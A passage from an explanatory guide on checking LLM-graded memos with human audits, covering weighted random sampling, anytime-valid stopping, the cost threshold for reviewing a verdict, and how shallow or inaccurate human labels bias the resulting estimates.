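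The council can give some memos a higher chance of being checked than others. It could check half of the memos about large budgets and a tenth of the rest, provided it chooses at random within each group and weights the results. Each checked memo would then count as two in the first group and as ten in the second. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops this idea for work that arrives over time. Its method decides at random whether to send each item to a person, keeps the checks within a budget, and allows the user to stop once the estimate is precise enough. In an ordinary study, stopping as soon as the result looks good would make the margin of error too small.

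The council also needs new human checks if the authors switch to a new model. If the council replaces only the grader, or rewrites the grader's prompt, it can run the new version on the memos that people have already checked. Keeping the grader's written reasons as well as its verdicts would also help the council find faults like the coffee agent's ignored notes.

Sampling keeps the average accurate, but to decide whether to check a single memo, the council has to weigh the cost of the check against the harm it might prevent. Suppose a check costs £40 of staff time and always finds a serious error, and that such an error costs £4,320, like the missing Sundays. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 40 / 4,320, or about 0.9%. In the example where 57% of passed memos are bad, the council should check every passed memo before acting on it. If a wrongly failed memo costs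 £150 to rewrite, checking failed memos is not worthwhile, because only 2% of them are good and a £40 check would save £3 on average. The council should still check a few at random to see whether the 2% has risen.

For important work, a grader is therefore most useful as a first filter. In the example, the council would avoid reading 700 of the 1,000 memos but lose 14 good ones. A person should still read some memos whatever the verdict, including those of a kind that the checked sample did not cover. Memos whose verdict changes when the council reruns the grader are also good candidates for human review. Agreement between verdicts is not a reason to skip that review, because a panel of graders can agree when its members share a mistake.

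### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human verdicts as correct. If the people who check the memos read quickly and never redo the costing, prediction-powered inference will still produce 59% with a narrow margin of error, but that figure will be the share of memos that satisfy a hurried reader. More labels of the same kind would narrow the margin without bringing the figure closer to the share of memos with a correct costing.

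People can also be less accurate than the model they are checking. Dorner and colleagues note that their theorem applies to any cheap evaluator, including crowdworkers, so a majority vote of crowdworkers adds little if it is less accurate than the model being evaluated. To check the costing, the council would do better to pay someone to redo the calculation on 50 memos than to collect 500 quick opinions.

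If people label effort by how much work seems to have gone into a memo, a corrected grader will accurately estimate how often memos look as if they took hard work. To estimate the effort actually spent, the council would need labels based on working records or other evidence from outside the text, at least for the checked sample.
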